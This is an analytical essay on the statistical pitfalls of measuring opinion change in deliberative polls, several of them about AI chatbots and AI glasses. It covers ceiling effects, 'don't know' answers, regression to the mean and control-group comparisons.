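In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted that discussion would push groups, especially like-minded ones, further in the direction they already leaned. Members would hear more arguments for the majority's side, and doubters might go along to avoid standing out. But a 2023 review of eighty papers, cited in *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), found about as many reporting that deliberation increased polarization as reporting that it reduced it.

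Some results from the 2023 AI poll look like what Sunstein predicted. Participants in all four countries started out against making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user, and ended up more strongly against it. The German average fell from 2.76 to 2.07, but the German control group's average also fell, by 0.50, so most of that change may have had nothing to do with the discussions. Other opinions moved toward the middle. Germans initially opposed letting informed users use chatbots however they like, including for romance, but their average rose from 3.77 to 4.31 after deliberation, a change significantly different from the control group's.

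The organizers reply to Sunstein that the random groups, the private second survey and the absence of votes on the proposals all guard against this. The briefing also supplies arguments that participants might not have raised themselves.

Random mixing works best when opinion is divided. If 80% of a country supports a proposal, a random group of ten will have two opponents on average, and about one group in nine will have none (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). When opinion is this lopsided, the minority's case depends heavily on how well the organizers have balanced the briefing and the experts.

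The Tanzanian experiment directly tested whether people move toward the majority view in their group. Sandefur and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups of about 15, so some groups happened to begin with more support for a policy than others. Members of those groups did not move further toward the policy, although with 25 groups at a time the researchers could have missed a small effect. People also did not move toward the views of the men, the wealthier participants or the facilitator in their group. An earlier study in São Tomé and Príncipe had found that group leaders largely drove the outcome of discussions about oil money, so leaders' influence is a real risk in some formats. Software runs the AI polls, so they have no human leader who could have this influence.

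Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups, applied it to a large randomized experiment, and found persuasion rather than polarization. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, studied America in One Room, a 2019 event with more than 500 registered voters. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on issues that had sharply divided them. This is evidence against the idea that deliberation always drives people apart. It does less to rule out conformity, because people who conform to a politically mixed group will also move closer together.

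Goyal and colleagues tried to tell conformity from reconsideration using Meta's forums of 2022, which was about virtual reality, and 2023. They reasoned that if everyone simply drifts toward the average, the people who liked a proposal most at the start will still like it most at the end. If people rethink their views, some will change places. A statistic called Kendall's τ (tau) measures this. Take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who gave the higher rating in the first survey also gave the higher rating in the second:

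τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

A τ of 1 means nobody changed places, and a τ of 0 means the second order is unrelated to the first. On the typical question in 2023, τ was 0.327 among participants and 0.385 in the control group, so about 66% of pairs of participants kept their order, compared with 69% of pairs of controls. Participants had the lower τ on 41 of 44 questions in 2023 and on 69 of 71 in 2022.

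Deliberation reliably reshuffled opinions, but only a little more than in the control group, where people had nothing to discuss. Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reshuffling as a sign of genuine reconsideration. Conformity could also explain it, because they compared people across the whole sample and not within each room. Suppose one person starts at 7 in a skeptical room and drops to 5, while another starts at 6 in an enthusiastic room and rises to 7. Both have moved toward their own group's view, and their order has reversed.

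Results from the same forums offer little support for a general rule that deliberation polarizes people or brings them to consensus. After the 2022 discussions, ratings were more spread out than before on 28 of 71 questions and less spread out on the other 43. In 2023, they were more spread out on only four of 44 questions.

To study what happens inside the rooms, Goyal and colleagues used a third event, a 2021 deliberation on political and climate reforms with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. A language model labeled 6,232 statements from the transcripts as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). The researchers then compared each room's average label with the change in its ratings, adjusting for its starting ratings. A room whose statements averaged 1.5 moved about 0.8 points further in favor, on the 0–10 scale, than one whose statements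 averaged 1. The pattern was somewhat weaker, but still clear, among people who had said nothing about the proposal.

That is a large difference, given that the median change in the AI glasses poll was about a third of a point. Participants' ratings may depend a good deal on what they hear from the few people in their room. These influences should largely average out over many rooms, but the answers of people who shared a room are no longer fully independent. Tests that treat them as independent, such as ordinary t-tests, will produce too many significant results.

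The link was stronger in rooms where speakers justified their views more, which Goyal and colleagues see as support for the theory that reasons change minds. But they measured justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people without being a good reason. Statements that introduced new ideas had no detectable extra effect. The study had no control group, and the researchers do not claim that the statements caused the changes. The briefing may already have persuaded people, who then said so in the discussion.

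### How long changed opinions last

In most deliberative polls, including the one in New Haven, participants take the final survey at the end of the event, when the arguments are fresh. A developer would want to know whether people still hold those opinions when the product reaches them.

The Tanzanian experiment provides the clearest evidence for the first few weeks. The effects of about 0.3 standard deviations come from phone interviews weeks after the participants had gone home. The researchers did not measure opinions on the last day, so the effects may have been larger at first and then faded. Still, a substantial change remained after people had returned to their usual sources of news and conversation.

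The organizers of two American events surveyed participants again long afterward and compared them with a control group. About a year after America in One Room, around the 2020 presidential election, participants and the control group differed significantly in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. In 2021, a group of 962 Americans deliberated about climate and energy on the same online platform that hosts the AI polls. Before the 2022 midterm elections, participants who considered climate important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress than people in the control group who considered it equally important.

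These results suggest that a few days of deliberation can affect people a year later. But someone might become more interested in politics, and vote differently as a result, while drifting back to their old opinion on a particular proposal. A developer therefore cannot use the voting results to estimate how much of a two-point change in a rating would remain after a year.

No one has published a follow-up of this kind for an AI poll. Chang and colleagues describe only two surveys in 2023, and the results of the later polls also cover only two. The 2023 participants' support for reminding users less often that they are talking to a bot might have lasted a week or years. A third survey would have to include the control group, because chatbots have changed so much since 2023 that people who never deliberated may also have changed their minds.

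## How scale limits and "don't know" answers distort measured change

The limits of the 0–10 scale and "don't know" answers can each alter the size of a published change of opinion, and sometimes its direction. Someone who already gives a proposal 10 cannot rate it higher after hearing a new argument for it. A participant who answers "don't know" before the weekend of deliberation has no position on the scale, but may have one afterward.

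### How the ends of the scale hide change

A ceiling effect is the loss of information when opinions are at the top of a scale and the survey cannot record them as any higher. The same problem at the bottom of the scale is called a floor effect. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) describes scores as bunching near the limit, where the measure becomes insensitive to changes in what it is meant to measure.

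A simple model gives an idea of how much goes missing. Suppose each person has an underlying opinion that can be any number. The survey records it accurately between 0 and 10, but records anything above 10 as 10 and anything below 0 as 0. Underlying opinions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5, so about two-thirds of people are within 2.5 points of the average. Discussion then moves everyone up by exactly one point:

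| Underlying average | Recorded average | Recorded rise | People at 10 | Recorded standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 6 | 5.00 → 5.95 | 0.95 | 2% → 5% | 2.40 → 2.36 |
| 7 → 8 | 6.86 → 7.70 | 0.84 | 12% → 21% | 2.25 → 2.06 |
| 8.5 → 9.5 | 8.08 → 8.73 | 0.65 | 27% → 42% | 1.93 → 1.63 |

The same change of opinion looks about a third smaller when the average rating starts at 8.5 than when it starts at 5, because each small rise is recorded only for people whose opinions are still within the scale's limits. When the average starts at 5, about 95% of people are within the limits at first and 94% at the end, so the recorded average rises by 0.95. When it starts at 8.5, that share drops from 73% to 58%, and the recorded average rises by only 0.65. A loss of support is understated in the same way when a proposal starts at 1.5.

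Some ratings in the AI glasses poll were close enough to the ends of the scale for its limits to affect measured change. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that average American support for wearers controlling when the glasses process their surroundings rose 0.64 points, from 7.95 to 8.59. Average support for always-on glasses fell 0.77 points, from 3.12 to 2.35. If the model above describes these participants, the underlying changes were a rise of about 0.94 and a fall of about 0.91, so opinion moved by roughly the same amount on both. These estimates assume a standard deviation of 2.5. The lab does not publish how many people answered exactly 0 or 10, which a proper correction would require.

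Many averages in the AI polls lie between 3 and 7. For small changes in that range, in the model, the measured change is at most about 13% smaller than the true change. This distortion mostly affects the proposals people feel most strongly about, but these are also the proposals a developer is most likely to turn into rules.

Wang and Li (2025) found similar results in simulations for *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*. They generated before-and-after scores with a known change of half a standard deviation, then capped them at a maximum. An ordinary comparison of averages understated the change by about 15% when 10% of people started at the maximum, by 28% when 20% did, and by 39% when 30% did.

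A ceiling can also make the measured average change when the true average does not. In another set of simulations, the true average stayed the same, but the second scores were 1.5 times as spread out as the first. The scale recorded decreases but not increases past its maximum, so the measured average fell. With 200 people, 20% of whom started at the ceiling, the standard test found a significant change 52% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 500 people, it did so 92% of the time, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias. If discussion divides people over a popular proposal, it could therefore look as though the discussion made the proposal less popular.

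A ceiling doesn't necessarily explain a missing effect. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a dispute over a 2008 experiment by Schnall, who found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. A replication found no difference. Schnall replied that too many participants in the replication had given the maximum rating for a difference to show. Other researchers reanalyzed the data with a method designed for capped scores and still found no significant effect. Another researcher simulated data with a similar ceiling and estimated that the ordinary test would have detected the original effect 70% to 84% of the time. A developer who finds no change in a proposal rated 8.5 should check for a ceiling, but people may simply not have changed their minds.

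Ceilings affect quizzes too. In the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, participants who answered most of the factual questions correctly at the start had little room to improve. Other research suggests that people who know a lot about a subject also tend to learn the most about it, so Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell warn in *Considered Opinions* that those who learned most could appear to have learned least. They therefore measured learning by the final quiz score instead of the gain. Anyone using the five factual questions from the 2023 chatbot poll to test whether learning changes opinions would face the same problem.

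### When the choice of measure reverses a comparison

Percentages have limits too, at 0 and 100. The rises in the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives look different depending on how one allows for this:

| Sample | Share positive | Rise in points | Share of possible gain | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | 77.6% → 81.7% | 4.1 | 18% | 0.25 |
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% → 54.4% | 4.6 | 9% | 0.18 |
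| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 75.5% → 83.9% | 8.4 | 34% | 0.53 |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% → 47.2% | 9.0 | 15% | 0.37 |

In percentage points, Americans moved slightly more than Brazilians in 2023, but only 22.4% of Brazilians were left to win over, compared with 50.2% of Americans. As a share of the possible gain, the Brazilian rise was twice as large. The comparison between Saudi Arabia in 2024 and the United States in 2025 reverses in the same way.

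The last column uses odds, which are the share of people who hold a view divided by the share who don't. In Brazil the odds of a positive view rose from 3.46 to 4.46, which is a 29% increase. In the United States they rose from 0.99 to 1.19, a 20% increase. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, so that equal proportional changes have equal size:

log-odds = ln(share who hold the view ÷ share who do not)

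Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does going from 90% to 93.1%. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, so a change near 100% counts for more than an equally large percentage-point change near 50%.

None of these measures is the true one. Percentage points are the natural choice for a company that wants to know how many more users will welcome a feature. Using the share of possible gain assumes that everyone who was not yet positive is equally open to persuasion, although the last few may be the hardest to persuade. Brazil's rise was 18% of the possible gain, but an exact reversal would be only 5% of the possible loss. In log-odds, a rise and its reversal have the same size. Log-odds measure persuasion well if people's underlying leanings follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, with the same spread in both countries, and if everyone in a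 country shifts by the same amount. The polls don't provide a way to check these conditions.

The 2023 samples are also too small to distinguish a rise of 4.1 points from one of 4.6. Brazilians and Americans seem to have moved by similar amounts, and which group appears to have moved more depends on the measure.

### Corrections and what they assume

Researchers often ignore ceilings. Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, reviewed psychology and education articles that mentioned the problem. Of the 33 that compared averages with a t-test, 19 treated the capped scores as true values. Four discarded them, which biases the average more. If 20% of people are at the ceiling, keeping their scores makes the average about 0.11 standard deviations too low, while removing them makes it 0.35 too low. On a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2.5, those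 errors are about 0.3 and 0.9 points.

A better method is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958 for data with a limited range. It treats a rating of 10 as "10 or more" and a rating of 0 as "0 or less", then fits a normal distribution to the ratings in between and the number of people at each end. In simulations by Wang and Li, this removed nearly all of the bias. They also applied it to real data from a memory test in which 96 people recalled lists of 12 words. A third of the participants had perfect scores on the earlier of two occasions. The ordinary average rose by 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), while the Tobit model estimated a significant rise of 0.38 words (p = 0.045).

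A ceiling can also weaken the measured link between people's earlier and later scores. *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes* (2026) covers 4,059 ratings of mood after class, 28.8% of which were at the top of a seven-point scale. Each extra point of mood before class went with 0.28 extra points afterward in an ordinary model and 0.63 in a Tobit model, which adjusts for the ceiling. The two models also handled repeated ratings by the same child differently, so the ceiling may not explain the whole gap.

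The simulations were a favorable test of the Tobit model because Wang and Li drew the underlying scores from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. Survey opinions may instead form two camps, one near 0 and one near 10, and the model would then extrapolate from the wrong distribution.

It is also debatable whether an opinion can go beyond 10. Someone who recalls all 12 words in a memory test could plausibly have recalled a 13th, but a rating of 10 for "strongly support" might mean that the person supports the proposal completely. In that case the recorded rise is the real one, and a Tobit model would overstate it. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* (2020), a simulation study of health questionnaires, advises researchers to check whether the underlying quantity is continuous and extends past the end of the scale before they use the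 model.

Ordinal models assume less about the numbers. They use the order of the ratings but don't require the step from 6 to 7 to equal the step from 7 to 8. The model estimates cut-points along an underlying scale and treats a 10 as anything above the highest one. It still assumes a shape for the distribution of underlying opinions, and it normally assumes that the cut-points are in the same place in both surveys. Deliberation could make the second assumption false. A participant who has heard the best objections to a proposal may reserve 10 for proposals with no objections, and so rate this one lower while supporting it as much as before.

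Šimkovic and Träuble compared many such corrections in simulations and found that the best choice depended on how the ceiling arose. A log transformation worked well for some kinds of data and a log-odds transformation for others. Tests based only on the order of the scores did best when the scores could take just a few values. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend studying the scale before choosing a method. Nobody appears to have done this for the lab's 0–10 ratings.

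A finer scale can reduce this distortion a little. In the model with an underlying average of 8.5, about 34% of people would answer 10 on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, and about 28% would answer 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. The share falls only slightly because most of these people hold opinions beyond the end of either scale. Asking about a more demanding proposal should help more. If nearly everyone wants wearers to control their AI glasses, asking whether wearers should have this control even if it makes the glasses less useful would probably spread the answers out.

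The 2023 poll included one comparative question, which asked participants to weigh one proposal against another. They placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10 between letting people use chatbots in their relationships even if the other person doesn't know, and letting them do so only if the other person does. Chang and colleagues found that the Spanish average moved significantly toward disclosure, from 6.89 to 7.31. The separate ratings of the two options don't show this shift, because both rose by about 0.2 points. (The Spanish control group also moved toward disclosure, by 0.28, so deliberation may not have caused the shift.) The scale still limited how far answers could move toward disclosure, especially in Germany, where the average started at 7.69.

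Comparative questions measure priority, which can move in the opposite direction from support. The 1994 poll on crime asked people to rank the three most effective of six ways to reduce it. Their choices received 4, 3 and 2 points and the other options 1 each, so one option could gain only if another lost. The average for people taking responsibility for their own property rose from 1.64 to 1.90. On a separate five-point question, however, support for people making their property more secure fell from 4.26 to 4.11. Participants had lost much of their faith in reducing unemployment and poverty as a way to fight crime, so points shifted from that option to others.

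### What a ceiling costs in AI training

A developer can turn ratings into comparisons by assuming that a person prefers whichever proposal they rated higher. A ceiling removes some of these comparisons. Suppose everyone supports proposal B one point more strongly than proposal A, and the underlying average for A is 8.5. On the model above, 27% of people give both proposals 10, so they seem to have no preference even though they prefer B. If the developer drops these ties, the people who support both proposals most strongly no longer affect the ranking. If the developer compares averages instead, the recorded gap is 0.65 points rather than 1.

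This could easily happen with the 2023 results. After deliberating, Spaniards gave an average of 7.67 to chatbots using past conversations if the user is informed, and 8.15 if the user can also delete them. A participant who gave 10 to both endorsed both rules without showing whether the option to delete matters. A product team deciding whether to build that option or something else would want to know, and could find out by asking participants to choose between the two rules.

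The scale limit may also hide more differences in one wave of ratings than in the other. If deliberation makes a set of popular proposals more popular, more of the second-wave ratings will be tied at 10. A developer could then have better-informed ratings but find it harder to rank the proposals. Participants who begin at 10 can only stay there or fall, and some would fall through regression to the mean even if nothing had persuaded them.

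A ceiling can also make people appear to have moved closer together. In the model, moving the underlying average from 8.5 to 9.5 reduces the recorded standard deviation from 1.93 to 1.63, although the underlying opinions are exactly as far apart as before. This happens because more supporters are recorded at the top of the scale, which hides the differences among them.

This effect is small for most of the changes in the AI polls. A rise of a third of a point from an underlying average of 7 would reduce the recorded standard deviation by only about 0.06. It could still change a count of how many proposals became more or less divisive, because a tiny reduction counts the same as a large one. Before announcing a consensus on a popular proposal, researchers should check whether the people who rated it below 10 also moved closer together.

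### When people stop answering "don't know"

Fewer people usually answer "don't know" after deliberation than before. Among Americans in the AI glasses poll, the share who answered "don't know" or gave no answer fell on all 27 proposals, by 3.3 to 10.5 points. When these people give a rating instead, they add to support, opposition or the middle of the scale, even if nobody who already had an opinion changes it.

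Suppose that 40 out of 100 people support a proposal, 40 oppose it and 20 don't know. After discussion the 20 split evenly, so 50 support it and 50 oppose it. A journalist could truthfully report a ten-point rise in either support or opposition, although the balance between them has not changed.

One way to see the difference is to divide by the number of people with an opinion, including those in the middle, instead of by all participants. In Germany in 2023, for example, 42.3% agreed at first that chatbots meant for amusement should be unpredictable and edgy, and 19.2% didn't know. Support among those with an opinion was therefore 42.3 ÷ 80.8, or 52.4%. The table makes the same calculation for three proposals:

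| Proposal and answer | "Don't know" | Share of all participants | Share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgy entertainment chatbots, Germany: support | 19.2% → 5.3% | 42.3% → 47.7% | 52.4% → 50.4% |
| Always-on AI glasses, US: opposition | 13.3% → 3.9% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 63.1% → 75.7% |
| AI glasses that ask permission to record, US: support | 14.9% → 4.4% | 41.3% → 46.0% | 48.5% → 48.1% |

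German support for edgy chatbots rose by 5.4 points among all participants but fell by 2.0 points among those with an opinion. Whether the proposal had a majority also depends on which group is counted, which matters if a company adopts only proposals that more than half of people support. Among all American participants, support for glasses that work out what to record and then ask permission rose, and so did opposition. Among those with an opinion, neither rose, and opposition was about 34.5% both before and after deliberation.

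Opposition to always-on glasses grew by 18.0 points among all participants and by 12.6 points among those with an opinion. The larger figure includes people who had no view before deliberation and then came to oppose the glasses. Their change is real, but they formed a first opinion rather than changing an existing one.

The published shares put some limits on how large each effect was. Only 13.3% of Americans began without an opinion on always-on glasses. Even if all of them became opponents, at least 4.7 points of the 18.0-point rise in opposition must have come from people who had been in favor or in the middle. In Germany, the whole rise in support for edgy chatbots could have come from the 19.2% who had not known what to think, so the shares don't show that anyone else moved to support.

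Percentages on either base do not track the same people across both surveys. The Germans with an opinion after the discussions include many who had none before and who may have leaned differently from the rest. A table showing how many people moved from each first answer to each second answer would resolve this, but the lab's reports do not include one.

A fall in "don't know" answers is not necessarily a benefit of deliberation in itself. Chang and colleagues conclude that the discussions made participants more decisive about whether chatbots should be humanlike, but the German answers on edgy chatbots fit this description less well. "Don't know" fell by 13.9 points, while the share in the middle rose by 7.5 points, more than support or opposition did. Many participants may have moved from "don't know" to the middle of the scale, still without taking a side. Some may also have felt that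 they ought to give a number after a weekend of discussion. The published control-group ratings are averages, so they do not show whether "don't know" answers also became rarer among people who had no discussions.

Some people who have no opinion give an answer instead of choosing "don't know", and political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. *Considered Opinions* cites Philip Converse's finding that when people answered the same questions two years apart, the results looked much as if a small group had given fixed answers and a much larger group had answered at random. A first-wave rating of 5 may therefore come from someone who has weighed both sides or from someone who has never thought about the question. Calculating percentages only among people who gave an opinion removes only those who admit to having none.

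### How the averages treat "don't know"

Average ratings have a similar problem. Researchers can leave "don't know" answers out, count them as 5, or include only people who gave a number both times. In its reports on the 2023 and AI glasses polls, the lab does not explain which method it used.

The published figures do rule out a cruder method, which would be to count "don't know" as 0. Before deliberating, 42.7% of Americans in 2023 agreed that a chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside it. Another 11.5% were in the middle, 22.3% disagreed and 23.5% didn't know. The highest possible average under that method would come from every supporter answering 10 and every opponent answering 4:

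0.427 × 10 + 0.115 × 5 + 0.223 × 4 + 0.235 × 0 = 5.74

The published average is 5.92, so the lab must have handled the "don't know" answers another way. It could have left them out or counted them as 5, since both are consistent with the published figures.

The choice between those two methods matters most when many people stop answering "don't know". The German average for edgy chatbots rose from 5.64 to 5.89. If the lab left out "don't know" answers, this 0.25-point rise is the change in the average rating among people with an opinion. If it counted them as 5, the average among people with an opinion rose by only about 0.15, from 5.79 to 5.94. The rest of the published rise would come from fewer people being counted as 5, which is below the average among people with an opinion.

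With either method, the average rose while the share of supporters among people with an opinion fell. This is possible because opposition in that group fell even more, from 27.0% to 24.2%, and the share in the middle grew. Someone relying on the average would conclude that Germans had become more favorable to edgy chatbots, while someone relying on the share of supporters would conclude the opposite.

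Averaging the change only among people who gave a number both times would show how far those who started with an opinion had moved by the end. It would leave out everyone who formed an opinion during the weekend, and on an unfamiliar subject these may be the people whom deliberation affected most. Publishing that average alongside the number of people who went from "don't know" to each side would be more informative, because a developer could then see how many participants had changed their minds and how many had formed an opinion for the first time.

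## Regression to the mean and what control groups correct

A participant's rating can change even if their opinion has not. The first rating may partly reflect tiredness, a misreading of the proposal or an alarming news story the person had just seen. Such effects mostly cancel out in the average of a whole sample, but not among people whom a researcher picks because their first rating was high or low. Those people tend to score nearer the average when they answer again, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

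A control group can show how much ratings change without deliberation if it resembles the participants. In the 2023 poll on chatbots, the German controls and participants started with noticeably different ratings, so several of the German results depend on how the analysis adjusts for that difference.

### Why extreme ratings move toward the average

Francis Galton first described regression to the mean more than a century ago, according to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*. He found that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents, and that the children of short parents are, on average, taller.

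To apply this to opinions, suppose that each rating is the sum of a settled opinion and a passing influence, and that the passing influences in the two surveys are unrelated. The test-retest correlation, r, is a measure of how closely the same people's answers agree across two surveys when nothing has intervened. If r is 0.6, settled opinions account for 60% of the variance in ratings (the square of the standard deviation) and passing influences for the other 40%. Someone who rates a proposal four points above the average therefore has a settled opinion that is, on average, only 2.4 points above it. With m as the sample's average and x as the first rating:

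expected second rating = m + r(x − m)

If m is 6 and r is 0.6, the formula gives these results:

| First rating | Expected second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | −1.6 |
| 8 | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 | +2.0 |

Nobody in this example has changed their mind. The sample's average stays at 6, and its spread stays the same. If the standard deviation is 2.5 in the first survey, the expected second ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and individuals' actual ratings scatter around them with a standard deviation of 2. Since 1.5² + 2² = 2.5², the standard deviation in the second survey is also 2.5. As some people leave the ends of the scale, others take their places. The formula also works backward, so people who give a 10 in the second survey gave an average of 8.4 in the first.

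The lab has not published test-retest correlations for its AI polls, but Goyal and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.385 in the 2023 control group. For normally distributed scores, r equals sin(πτ ÷ 2), which gives an r of 0.57. This is approximate because ratings in whole numbers are not normally distributed, but it suggests that 0.6 is a realistic value.

Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the correlation between people's first scores and their changes. If the scores are equally spread out both times, this correlation is −√((1 − r) ÷ 2), where r is the correlation between first and second scores. When r is 0.6, it is about −0.45. In medicine, patients with the highest blood pressure would show the largest falls even if a drug did nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the drug works best for them.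 A chart of participants' first ratings against their changes would slope downward for the same reason.

### Which findings regression can explain

Regression to the mean can create false support for any claim about people selected by their first rating, such as the claim that a proposal's initial opponents softened. If the average rating is 6 in both rounds and the correlation between rounds is 0.6, opponents who averaged 2 at first would average 3.6 the second time, and supporters who averaged 8.5 would average 7.5. An organizer could report both changes as evidence that people had listened to the other side, even though nobody had. The claim that people with extreme views moved the most has the same problem.

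Regression to the mean can also affect lists of the proposals that changed the most. Each measured change includes random error, which has probably inflated the largest ones. For the German results in 2023, the typical standard error appears to be about 0.22 points, judging by which changes differed significantly from the control group's. If deliberation had affected none of the 36 proposals, and their errors were independent, the largest difference would still typically be about half a point. Chang and colleagues single out the largest difference in each country, which was 1.15 points in Brazil and 1.01 in Germany. These are too large to be plausibly due to chance alone, but a repeat of the poll would probably find smaller differences for the same proposals.

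Regression to the mean affects the average of a whole sample much less, because nobody selected the participants based on their first ratings. With 400 people, a standard deviation of 2.5 and an r of 0.6, temporary influences would typically shift the average by only 0.08 points, and ordinary significance tests allow for that.

Regression does not by itself narrow the gap between groups defined by something other than their ratings, such as political parties. Chang and colleagues report that gaps between people who had used AI chatbots and people who hadn't generally narrowed in 2023, as both groups moved toward each other. Since having used a chatbot doesn't depend on happening to give an unusually high rating that day, each group should regress toward its own average, leaving the gap as it was. But if a researcher reports only the widest gaps, regression becomes a problem again, because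 chance is most likely to have widened those gaps.

Regression to the mean also would not reduce the overall spread of opinion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) examined 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including the one on chatbots. They found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points and the standard deviation of ratings fell by 0.13. Regression to the mean does not explain these declines, but they come from comparing surveys before and after deliberation without a control group, and the limits of the scale can make ratings look less spread out.

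### Extreme partisans in America in One Room

In America in One Room, voters discussed 47 policy proposals in 2019. Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of them as extremely polarized between the parties. For each of the 26, they looked separately at the "most polarized" partisans, meaning Democrats who had answered at one end of the scale (0 or 10) in the first survey and Republicans who had answered at the other. These two groups moved closer together on all 26 proposals.

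That result is almost automatic. The two groups start 10 points apart, the largest gap the scale allows, so if even one person in either group gives a different answer the second time, the averages move closer together.

Ratings of the Green New Deal, a plan to invest heavily in infrastructure and renewable energy, show how misleading this can be. Republicans' average support fell from 3.5 to 2.96, and the gap between the parties grew from 4.59 to 4.98 points. Yet the Republicans who had started at 0 rose to an average of 0.89, and the Democrats who had started at 10 fell to an average of 8.65, so the most polarized partisans appeared to converge by 2.24 points.

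A fairer test is whether extreme partisans moved further than regression and the general shift in their party would predict. If everyone in a party shifts by the same amount, the formula becomes:

expected second rating = party's second average + r(x − party's first average)

The table applies it to some of the published averages, again with r = 0.6:

| Proposal and party | Party average | Extreme partisans' first rating | Expected second rating | Actual second rating |
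|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees, Republicans | 7.05 → 4.72 | 10 | 6.49 | 6.49 |
| Continue protections for people brought to the US illegally as children, Republicans | 4.64 → 6.11 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Green New Deal, Republicans | 3.50 → 2.96 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Tax capital gains like wages, Democrats | 6.35 → 6.49 | 10 | 8.68 | 7.77 |
| Government-funded bond for every newborn, Democrats | 6.82 → 3.51 | 10 | 5.42 | 4.56 |
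| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, Republicans | 4.24 → 6.15 | 0 | 3.61 | 5.05 |

On refugees, Republicans who had given the highest possible rating came down by 3.51 points. The formula predicts exactly this drop, with 1.18 points from regression to the mean and 2.33 from the shift among Republicans in general.

Across both parties and all 26 proposals, extreme partisans moved an average of 1.99 points away from their end of the scale. The formula predicts 1.66, of which 1.21 is regression and 0.45 is the parties' own movement. If r were 0.49 instead of 0.6, the formula would predict all 1.99 points. The published averages therefore provide little evidence that people with extreme views were more open to persuasion than other members of their party. The last two rows of the table, on a trade agreement and an unfamiliar savings scheme, may be exceptions. Or r may have been lower for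 those two proposals because people's first answers on them were less stable than their answers on immigration.

The comparison with the control group is better evidence for the article's claim that deliberation moved extreme partisans. Controls who first answered 0 or 10 also regress toward the mean, so subtracting their change removes much of the regression from the result. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants converged significantly more than controls on all 26 proposals. This doesn't establish that extreme partisans moved more than moderates. The article's main tables also exaggerate the effect on extreme partisans, because they give these people's changes without subtracting the controls' change.

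The findings about whole parties are more reliable. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by about 0.9 points across the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues selected these proposals for being polarized in the first survey, which could have exaggerated the initial gaps. But with 178 Democrats and 120 Republicans, temporary influences on people's answers would typically change a gap by only about 0.2 points.

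Participants also rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 to 100. Republicans who gave extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals warmed toward Democrats by 24 points, compared with 10 points among Republicans who gave no extreme answers. For Democrats, the figures were 16 and 3 points. Fishkin and colleagues grouped people by their opinions on policy, not by the feelings they were measuring, which avoids most of the regression to the mean. But the group of Republicans with the most extreme opinions had only ten members, and their average starting rating was 5, so they had little room to become colder. The article also has no matching breakdown for the control group. The warming of 13 to 14 points among all partisans is more reliable, since the control group's feelings hardly changed.

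### What the 2023 control group changes

Researchers usually compare participants with controls by calculating a difference-in-differences, which is the change among participants minus the change in the control group:

effect = (participants' second average − participants' first average) − (controls' second average − controls' first average)

This removes anything that would have changed both groups equally. It requires assuming that, without deliberation, the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount, which *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (Ding and Li, 2019) calls "parallel trends".

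In 2023, Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of the four countries. Of the 144 differences, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. The count is less precise than it looks because participants' ratings are correlated across proposals, but it is good evidence that taking part changed some opinions.

The control group matters most for results that seem obvious without it. Participants in all four countries turned against chatbots using past conversations without telling the user:

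| Country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 | Yes |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 | No |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 | Yes |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 | Yes |

About half of the fall in Germany also occurred among Germans who had not deliberated. They may have seen news about data privacy, or the first survey may have made them think about the issue. Deliberation may still have had an effect in Germany. The estimated effect there has a margin of error of about half a point either way, and it is nearly the same as the statistically significant estimate in Spain.

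In the United States, 16 of 36 changes are significant in the before-and-after comparison, but only four are in the comparison with controls. The other 12 are not all false positives. On whether users should be able to control how predictable a chatbot is, American participants' ratings rose by 0.41 points and the controls' ratings did not change, yet the difference was not significant. The control group adds random error of its own, so with 393 participants and 244 controls, the margin of error on a difference-in-differences is about 60% wider than on the participants' change alone. A developer should treat such results as uncertain instead of discarding them.

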